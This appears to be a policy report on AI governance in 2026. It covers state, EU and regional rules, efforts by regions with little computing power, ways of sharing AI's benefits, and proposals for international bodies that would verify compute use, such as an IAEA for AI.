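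The federal government could still limit states' power to regulate AI. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to override those laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. None of the three main federal bills on frontier AI in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

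### Are other governments copying the EU?

The American laws resemble the EU's, but CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the 10²⁶ threshold that the states now use, and EU negotiators also looked to it. Some of the same people were also involved in both places. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then led a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped write both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. The evidence of direct EU influence is clearer for labelling. California moved the start of its law on marking AI-generated content to 2 August 2026, the date of the matching EU rule, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*.

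Few national governments have copied the Act. A study for CEPA, another Washington think tank, found that Peru had followed it most closely and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes an alternative in which the AI Act is one experiment among several and governments learn from each other's results. That fits the record better than the idea that a single law is spreading from Brussels.

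South Korea has come closest to combining the approaches. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, as the EU does, and on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as California does. Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in the country whom the science ministry can question. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

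Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on persuasion and contains no fines. The government can investigate cases of harm, advise companies and publish what it finds, and it expects companies to cooperate. This may work on Japanese firms that care about their standing with ministries and customers, but it seems unlikely to make a Californian developer delay a model.

Neither law is likely to change how anyone trains a frontier model, but a smaller country can still benefit from larger governments' rules by requiring developers to hand over the safety reports they already write for the EU and the incident reports they already send to California. Sharing copies would cost a company almost nothing, so it would have no reason to leave the market over the requirement.

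### Pressure on Brussels

The US government has objected to the EU's rules from the start. According to Bertuzzi, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and within weeks the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind that law, from entering the country. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reported that the White House's own approach, a September 2026 pact with AI companies, relies on them to police themselves.

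The chip threat is the serious one, because the EU's planned AI gigafactories will run on American chips. But so far the EU has kept its rules for frontier models and begun to enforce them. It delayed the rules on high-risk uses, but many Europeans, including Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted that delay for their own reasons. The Commission has not yet fined an American AI developer under the Act, and nobody knows how either side would react if it did.

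Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code. Losing ChatGPT in 2023 would have been an inconvenience for Europe. Such threats will be more effective if European hospitals and banks come to rely on the newest models for cyber defence. The EU could reduce this risk by letting approved defenders use a new model while the AI Office finishes its checks.

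Another objection is that regulation weakens the industry that gives a region its influence. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, from the economics newsletter Silicon Continent, points out that American companies produced 40 large models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, and argues that the Act will widen the gap. The Act cannot have caused much of the existing gap, since its duties on such models began only in August 2025. Europe's shortage of chips and investment explains more of it. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some founders, but the Act's strictest duties fall on models that few European companies can afford to train.

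The Brussels effect depends more on Europe's customers than on its developers. When the GDPR changed how American search engines and social networks handled data, Europe had none to rival them. Rules that slow the use of AI across the economy would do more damage to the EU's influence, because they would shrink the market that companies want to enter. By that reasoning, the Omnibus was a fairly good choice, because it gave hospitals, banks and employers more time to comply but kept the duties on developers of the largest models.

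## What can regions with little computing power do?

Most countries lack the means to bargain with the United States, regulate its companies or build a rival model. These require assets such as a supply-chain chokepoint, a market the size of the EU's or hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments in much of Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America have instead tried to pool their resources through regional organisations. India and the Gulf states have relied on their own size or wealth and made more progress, though they still use American chips.

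### Different risks and smaller budgets

Outsourcing companies in the Philippines, which run call centres and back offices for foreign firms, employ about 1.8 million people and earn nearly $40 billion a year. In early 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the country's House of Representatives, described the industry as "now under severe threat" from AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, House speaker says*.

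France can tax the extra profit if a French bank replaces its own call centre with AI. But if an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila, the extra profit arises in the United States, and the Philippines loses the wages, the tax on them and the dollars it uses to pay for imports. Raising the Philippine corporate tax would not recover any of these losses.

Many poorer countries also have more basic needs to pay for, such as electricity. Africa generates 3 per cent of the world's electricity, and about 600 million Africans have none, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The continent needs $130 billion to $170 billion of infrastructure investment a year and gets about $80 billion. The institute argues that Africa needs its own power plants and data centres to control the AI it uses. But people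 can use a model hosted abroad with only a charged phone and an internet connection, so spending on power and internet access will probably help more people, sooner, than spending on chips.

AI models may also work less well in these regions. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, used Wikipedia to generate more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries. Every model they tested did better on similar questions about Spain, although those questions may have been easier. The gap was about six points for Mistral's small model and two for its large one, so part of the problem may disappear as models improve. Speakers of languages with little written text, including many African languages, have less reason to expect this improvement.

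### The African Union's strategy and Africa's funds

The 55-member African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. *What AU's New Continental AI Strategy Means for African Businesses* (Hecks, 2025) lists the strategy's aims as benefiting from AI, building skills and other capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that African leaders have since shifted their focus from ethics and digital literacy to cloud infrastructure and shared computing.

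African leaders and institutions have announced or proposed several large funds for AI. A declaration with 54 signatories, launched in Kigali in April 2025, included a $60 billion Africa AI Fund (TechArena, 2025). About a year later, News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* still treated the fund as a promise that leaders had to carry out. The African Development Bank has an initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to AlgeriaTech. In November 2026 the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). That same month the bank warned that Africa was gaining little from the global AI investment boom (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

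Help with a named supplier and named users is much smaller. In February 2026 the Nairobi AI Forum (2026) announced that the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca and a partner would provide 1.5 million hours of chip time to 130 African innovators. That equals about 170 chips running for a year, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could supply it in under three days. Still, each innovator gets an average of just over one chip for a year, enough to adapt a small speech model to a local language.

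Nigeria has proposed that African countries pool their computing power so that researchers can run projects too large for any one country (Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). Pooling would let a researcher in Nairobi use a machine in Lagos that would otherwise be idle, though it would not add any chips.

The strategy may matter more in diplomacy. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents it as a way for African governments to agree on a position before international talks reach their final stages. This takes little money, and a bloc of 55 votes is valuable in any body where each country has one vote.

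### ASEAN's voluntary approach

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance in 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in 2025. A working group chaired by Singapore develops the region's frameworks. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* notes that the guide is voluntary, so its effect depends on how closely members follow it. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation*, from Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI), finds the region better at defining principles than at providing the staff and systems to enforce them.

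ASEAN's leaders agreed in October 2025 to create an AI safety network. They planned to open its headquarters in Malaysia in early 2026, with a secretariat and a council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. Ministers endorsed the network in January and chose Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). In July, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising to establish it formally "within this year" (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

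Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues for binding rules rather than soft law and names Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste as the ASEAN members least ready for AI. But these four would struggle to enforce such rules without trained staff. At first, they would gain more from a network that sent them test results and advice from Singapore, which already has an AI safety institute. Singapore has also built SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region's languages that its neighbours can use without paying to develop them.

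### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, coordinated Latin America's shared model, Latam-GPT, with more than sixty institutions across the region. The model cost about $550,000, according to De Santos Pascual (2026) in *What is Latam-GPT*. That is about one two-thousandth of the $1.15 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026. The Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean paid most of the cost according to De Santos Pascual, but a little less than half according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities*.

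The project was so cheap because CENIA built on an existing model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. It trained the model further on about 230 billion words from the region, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese.

CENIA released the model in June 2026 without any test results, so vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, an independent evaluation by a language-model researcher, compared it with three others:

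| Test, in Spanish (per cent correct) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Latin American culture, 500 questions checked by people | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General academic knowledge | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored two or three points higher than Meta's own version of Llama on regional culture, but 16 points lower on academic knowledge. It may have forgotten old skills while learning new material, which vgaraujov considers the most likely cause. Gemma 4, a free Google model less than half the size, did far better on the smaller culture test. These results come from single runs, but a hospital in Lima choosing a model would have little reason to pick Latam-GPT.

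Few people seem to have done so. In late July, LatamGPT's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed the number 891, apparently its downloads over the previous month. CENIA's new director still plans another version and a network of regional centres (Zecchetto (2026), in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*).

The text that CENIA collected and the questions it wrote will probably be useful for longer than the model itself. Anyone can use the questions to test a new model's knowledge of the region, and developers could use the text to improve models that are already good at mathematics. A region with $550,000 should probably spend it on data and tests and leave others to pay for training.

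Sharing computing power would be harder in Latin America than sharing data, because Brazil has over 90 per cent of the region's computing capacity, according to ILIA, a regional AI index. Chile tops the index for 2026 but has just 2.1 per cent of the region's AI chips (Nogales (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*). Brazil would therefore supply most of any regional pool, and would want something in return.

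### India and the Gulf states

India has enough people and money to run a programme of its own. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. By early 2026 the mission was offering start-ups and researchers some 38,000 chips for less than a dollar an hour each. One of the companies it supports, Sarvam AI, has trained a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages from scratch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls India's strategy "hybrid" because the country builds its own language models and public computing but gets most of its chips and cloud services from American companies.

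India's 38,000 chips are about half of what the EU wants in each of its smaller gigafactories, so they will not produce a frontier model. India gets more bargaining power from its users. OpenAI said in February 2026 that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week, and it had already offered Indians a year of a paid plan for free. AI companies don't need to make such offers to win users in Laos. But India's users did not protect it from the June cut-off. Its IT industry, which employs more than five million people, also faces the same threat as Philippine call centres.

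The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital, land and cheap energy, and they have used them to obtain chips. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in America at least as large as those at home. That November the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment from its systems to win American trust.

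The two companies' allowance is almost twice what India had gathered for its national programme. But American companies will use much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the Iranian strikes of March 2026 showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. Few other countries could make the same offer. The Emirates had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than ten times Kenya's annual output.

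### What governments promised in New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted an international AI summit, the first in its series to be held in a developing country. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They backed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of AI applications that other countries could copy. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings.

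These promises came with few targets or deadlines and no penalties, so it is hard to say how far anyone has kept them. The companies had also started this work before they made the promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both published large studies of how people use their models in September 2025, and OpenAI released a test of Indian languages and culture that November. If they publish more, the summit may have had little to do with it.

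The June cut-off was the charter's first real test. The charter is not binding, so the American order did not breach it. But its support for wider access did not protect India when access became a security question, and India's prime minister had to ask for access again at the G7.

### Three ways to share the gains

Benefit sharing means giving countries without frontier AI a claim on what it produces. Leading countries might agree to it out of generosity, to win support for safety rules, or to keep customers from turning to China. They could share computing power, money or access to models, though each option has its own problems.

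| What is shared | Why a supplier might refuse | Security problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips are scarce, so every hour given away is an hour the supplier cannot sell or use | Users could train dangerous models, or pass the chips on to a rival state |
| Access to models | Discounts lower revenue, and buyers may resell cheap access | Criminals could misuse the models, and competitors could train their own on the answers |
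| Revenue | Shareholders and the supplier's own government want the money | Little from the technology, though a corrupt or hostile government could misuse the cash |

A country that shares hardware can lose control over how it is used. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. A supplier of AI computing can reduce this risk by keeping the chips at home and letting foreign researchers use them remotely, as Cineca can, but the supplier can then also cut off their access.

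Access to models is the easiest of the three to offer, because a developer that has already trained a model can serve another user fairly cheaply. But the recipient remains as dependent on the developer as any other customer. Publishing the model removes that dependence, but the developer can then never withdraw the model from criminals.

Money is the most flexible form of help, since a government can spend it on teachers or power lines if those are more urgent. In 2020 Oxford researchers proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies may find this easy to sign while such profits are remote, but once they earned them, they would also have a great deal of money to spend on getting out of the promise. One per cent of the operating profit that Anthropic expected for the second quarter of 2026 would be $5.6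 million, or less than half a cent for each person in Africa. If AI companies one day earned $1 trillion a year, 1 per cent would be $10 billion, about a twentieth of what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

Poorer countries should therefore ask for access now, when it is easy to grant, and try to get financial promises written into binding law while the sums still look small.

### Buying together or choosing a patron

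Small countries can also try to get better terms as customers. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* calls for African countries to share clusters of chips and buy computing together to gain bargaining power. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country can control every layer of AI, and they recommend alliances and a range of suppliers. The opposing view is that regional bodies take years to agree, and that a government will get more, sooner, by committing to one supplier.

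Governments faced the same choice over vaccines, which they could buy separately or together. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization has run a fund that buys vaccines for countries across Latin America and the Caribbean. It combines their orders, negotiates one price for all of them, from small islands to Brazil, and gives them short-term credit. Manufacturers get large, predictable orders.

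Pooling did much worse in an emergency. COVAX, a worldwide scheme to buy Covid vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little under half. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports that spring when its own people needed the doses. Israel made a deal with Pfizer, offering data on how well the vaccine worked in return for fast deliveries. By the end of March 2021, Israel had given both doses to more than half its population, while the first COVAX shipment had reached Africa only in late February.

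Israel's vaccine deal with Pfizer supports the case for choosing a patron, but Israel could pay high prices and had unusually good medical records to trade. Most poor countries had nothing comparable to offer Pfizer, and they have little to offer OpenAI.

A government can also find it hard to leave a foreign patron, whether American or Chinese. According to CSET, Chinese firms such as Zhipu sell systems that a government can host on its own soil but that still leave it dependent on Chinese technology. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes a hypothetical Latin American government that buys cameras and policing software on credit from a foreign consortium. When citizens ask why the system flags innocent people, officials learn that the code is a trade secret and that they could lose their financing and updates if they press for an answer. A government should therefore settle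 its rights to inspect and replace a system before it signs a contract.

Buying AI services for everyday use seems more like buying routine vaccines than emergency ones. Several companies sell them, cheap open-weight models limit what those companies can charge, and a ministry can usually wait a few months for a better deal. A regional fund could collect orders from schools and hospitals, ask for bids and test each model in the languages its members speak. It could avoid COVAX's mistake of relying too heavily on one country's suppliers by always keeping a supplier outside the United States, or an open-weight model running on machines in the region.

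Buying together would do much less to secure the newest models in a shortage, when suppliers and their governments put their own users first. A country with spare hydropower or a good harbour for undersea cables could try for a separate deal. But most small states have nothing like that to offer, so they would give up little by buying together.

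## Which international bodies and agreements have been proposed, and which exist?

Buying together can get small countries better terms, but it gives them no say in how the leading companies develop AI. Researchers and politicians have proposed international bodies that might. Most of the proposals borrow from older arrangements for climate science, nuclear energy or satellites:

| Purpose | Historical model | How it would work | Who would join | Weakest point |
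|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | IPCC, the UN's climate panel | Scientists review research for governments | Almost every country | Companies hold much of the evidence |
| Inspect | IAEA, the nuclear agency | Inspectors check companies and data centres against common standards | Countries with large data centres | The United States and China would have to let inspectors in |
| Restrict chips | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Producers sell leading chips only to countries with certified rules | The United States and its chipmaking allies, then their customers | Smuggling, and resentment among countries left out |
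| Build AI jointly | Intelsat, a satellite consortium | Members pay for one developer and share control of it | The United States and its allies | The United States has little reason to share control |
| Hold a monopoly | The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 | One international laboratory builds the most advanced AI, and members ban all others | Every country able to build frontier models | Nobody can yet check that the others have stopped |

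### Agreeing on the evidence

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists review published research, and government delegates approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for their governments to dismiss the findings later. But a full round of reports takes five to seven years, and an AI report that took that long would describe obsolete models.

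The International AI Safety Report is much quicker to produce. Yoshua Bengio leads it at the request of governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Its experts published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments can comment on drafts but do not have to approve the wording, which saves time but makes the report easier to ignore. The United States backed the first full report but not the second.

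The UN has since created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel covers only civilian AI and publishes a yearly summary that does not recommend policies. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

These reports give countries with few AI experts a free second opinion on developers' claims. However, while climate scientists can measure the temperature themselves, AI companies own the most important models and decide which results to publish. Neither group of experts can demand to see an unreleased model.

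### Belfield's four institutions

The fullest plan for going beyond advice is Cambridge researcher Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It has four parts, and access to advanced chips is the main incentive to participate in each.

Under the proposed national rules, companies would tell their government before starting a very large training run. Later they would also have to assess its risks and perhaps get approval. They would protect their models from theft, report how they use their data centres and let outsiders test each model before release. In 2024 Belfield judged that no company could reliably keep out organised criminals, let alone foreign intelligence services.

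An **International AI Agency** would turn the national rules into common standards and check that members enforce them. It would also help members use AI, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. Belfield hoped it would grow out of the AI summits and the network of national testing institutes. Its staff would first check that companies had published what they promised, then monitor data centres remotely and eventually visit them.

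**A Secure Chips Agreement.** Under this proposal, chip producers would sell large numbers of leading chips only to countries that the new agency had certified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover only about one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect phones and laptops.

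Under a proposed **US-led allied project**, the American government, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together at secure sites in the United States. Users in member countries would access the models online, or a licensed company in each country would run a copy.

Suppose Brazil wanted 100,000 leading chips. It would pass a law on large training runs, and the agency would check that a Brazilian regulator enforced it. The United States and Taiwan would then allow the sale. If Brazil later stopped enforcing the law, it could keep its chips but not buy the next generation, and within a few years its data centres would be out of date. A few countries could start the scheme, because the United States and a handful of allies control the main chokepoints in chipmaking.

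The plan depends heavily on American cooperation. Belfield started from the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 and Congress has not replaced with a law. Under a strict reading of Belfield's rule, the United States might fail certification, and Taiwan would then have to stop sending it chips. Taiwan would not do that, so the United States would probably get an exemption.

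Smuggling also looks more serious than it did in 2024, when Belfield called it relatively small. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI compute.

Allies would have little formal power in the joint project. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting them, and thinks their main safeguard would be the right to leave. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Belfield thinks allies could get better terms by threatening to build a rival project, but doubts that they could easily carry out the threat while relying on American protection.

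Belfield compares the allied project with one run by companies and one run by the United States alone. The allied project ranks first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility.

### Shared control and monopoly

The United States could have built a worldwide communications satellite system alone in the 1960s, but it gave up some control by forming Intelsat because it wanted the prestige of an international organisation, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. The American member held about 61 per cent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent.

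An AI consortium on these terms would suit middle powers well, because they would get votes from the start and could gain influence later. But in his March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that American foreign policy has changed too much for such a deal. He thinks the United States no longer makes even minor concessions to allies in return for modest help. Also, Intelsat needed foreign ground stations to carry calls abroad, whereas an American AI company can already sell to foreigners over the internet.

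In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits, but would not restrict smaller AI systems. The ban would end the race between companies if every country with a frontier developer joined and kept to it.

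In 1946, the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs. China could object to MAGIC for much the same reason if American companies were ahead when the ban began. A single laboratory would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

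### How long nuclear inspection took

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its first safeguards, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in the early 1970s the IAEA settled on a standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material. Even then, inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, which had joined the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA approved stronger inspections for countries willing to accept them.

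Nuclear inspectors did not get good powers to look for hidden sites until more than forty years after Eisenhower's speech. If AI that can automate AI research arrives within a decade, as the Astralis Foundation assumes, an AI agency would have to develop several times as fast to have similar powers by then.

Countries accepted inspection partly because it gave them access to reactors and fuel, whose suppliers demanded safeguards, and reassured them that their neighbours were not building bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty because, although they were enemies, neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

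The best feature of Belfield's plan is that advanced chips could play the role that reactors and fuel played in nuclear control. But the NPT never required the United States or the Soviet Union to open its weapons sites. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept IAEA inspections voluntarily, and only at civilian sites. An AI agency that copied this arrangement exactly would have a serious gap, because it would inspect data centres in Canada and Kenya but not OpenAI's in the United States.

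Belfield's agency would also have to inspect the United States and China, and neither seems willing to allow it. According to the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the United States sees no need for a treaty when it can regulate its companies at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely.

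### What inspectors could check

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that uranium is physical and software is not. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity, which are hard to hide. If 2024 trends continued, the largest training run in 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Satellites can spot buildings on that scale, though they cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

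Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Belfield suggests giving each leading chip its own number and having companies record every sale and transfer in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Auditors could then visit data centres and check a random sample of the registered chips. If a data centre had registered 100,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere, an auditor who looked for 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

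Between visits, an agency could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only this chip can answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. In late 2025, Nvidia developed optional software that uses this method.

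Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. One proposal is to send demanding calculations to random chips without warning. Only an idle chip can finish them in time, so the auditor learns whether a chip is in use without seeing the owner's data. But this test doesn't show whether a busy chip is training a frontier model or answering questions for a bank. To find out, inspectors could have chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training, then repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results match. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole frontier training run when the developer is trying to cheat.

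Engineers could also build enforcement into the chips. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, and chips that start a large training run only if several parties approve it. The choice between these designs matters to middle powers because, after the June cut-off, few governments would want data centres that Washington could switch off remotely. Requiring several governments to approve a run would give each some control, though one hostile member could block everyone's work.

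Such features will take years to spread, because millions of chips already in use lack them. Even a perfect system for tracking chips would miss some dangers. Developers may find ways to train powerful models with fewer chips or to spread the work over many small sites, and Belfield accepts that either would greatly weaken the plan. Anyone who steals a finished model can copy it without leaving the kind of physical trace that uranium does.

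### What exists in December 2026

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | About 90 countries and organisations endorsed the 2026 declaration | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Once it is in force, countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used |
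| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Membership fees from countries, nothing from AI developers |

The AI summits first focused on the most dangerous models, then moved to other subjects. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments planned to propose thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. That summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused on investment and AI for the public good, and governments did not agree on any thresholds there. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced voluntary promises on wider access to AI.

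The Seoul promises had some lasting effect, since the EU and three American states now require safety frameworks by law. But negotiating at the meetings has become harder as they have grown. Before the New Delhi summit, Chatham House (2026) called the series "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and advised developing solutions in smaller groups first.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. It lets countries without AI companies raise their concerns in front of countries that have such companies. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither the Dialogue nor the scientific panel can produce binding rules, and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

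The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has written a treaty that would be binding. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States have signed, and Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified it in May 2026. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member countries. Magliveras found in late August that no country had ratified it, so it was almost certainly not in force by early December.

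The convention would do little about frontier AI. It covers public authorities' use of AI but lets each country choose how to deal with risks from private companies. It excludes national defence and most research before release, and countries need not apply it to national security. It could still help people treated unfairly by a government's AI system.

China's initiative has grown faster. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of ASEAN, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. WAICO's listed functions include training, matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, supporting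 open-source software and coordinating rules. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit, had called for a much stronger body, a World AI Organization with binding standards.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Members will try to decide by consensus and otherwise need a two-thirds majority of those voting. If all 38 countries ratify, 26 will make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision at a meeting of that size. China will have no formal veto but will have a lot of influence as founder, host and probably the main supplier of technology. WAICO may also accept money from companies if its council approves, so Chinese AI firms could help pay for an organisation that advises their customers.

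Membership could still be worthwhile for a country such as Laos, which needs training and affordable AI more than inspections of American laboratories. The main drawback may be displeasing the United States, as the draft State Department letter on Pax Silica suggests. Veronika Blablová of the think tank CEIAS calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warns Europeans against dismissing it.

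### Build now or wait for a crisis?

Leicht argued in the March 2025 essay that meaningful preventive governance was nearly impossible, because the United States wants little from other countries on AI rules and middle powers have too little leverage to change its position. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and their views keep changing as it improves. A negotiation that begins with deepfakes may have to cover unemployment or weapons before anyone can sign. By then senior politicians have taken over from the officials who made the first compromises, and the politicians see little reason to keep those compromises.

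Leicht expects narrow agreements after something goes wrong. One of his models is the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The deal dealt with one danger in one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia, but it began to collapse when the United States left in 2018. Leicht wants researchers to draft short agreements that leaders could adopt in part during a crisis, and wants more governments to understand AI before then. He also warns that rushed deals can be bad, citing the Treaty of Versailles.

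Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should start building a global AI agency now. The response to Chernobyl supports their argument. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. Governments could move that quickly partly because the agency already had staff, experts and a place to negotiate. The Iran nuclear deal also relied on the IAEA, whose inspectors checked whether Iran was complying.

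Wilkinson and colleagues find that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions and expertise. They cite Covid as a warning, however, because the global response was disjointed even though the World Health Organization was already more than seventy years old.

Events since March 2025 mostly support Leicht on binding limits, because no new international body can restrict a frontier developer. But his argument is a poor reason to stop building institutions that collect evidence and train inspectors, since a narrow deal made in a hurry would need that evidence and those inspectors. Drafting agreements early also takes few resources. Chatham House gives the example of a 2016 amendment on gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, which American officials had drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it.

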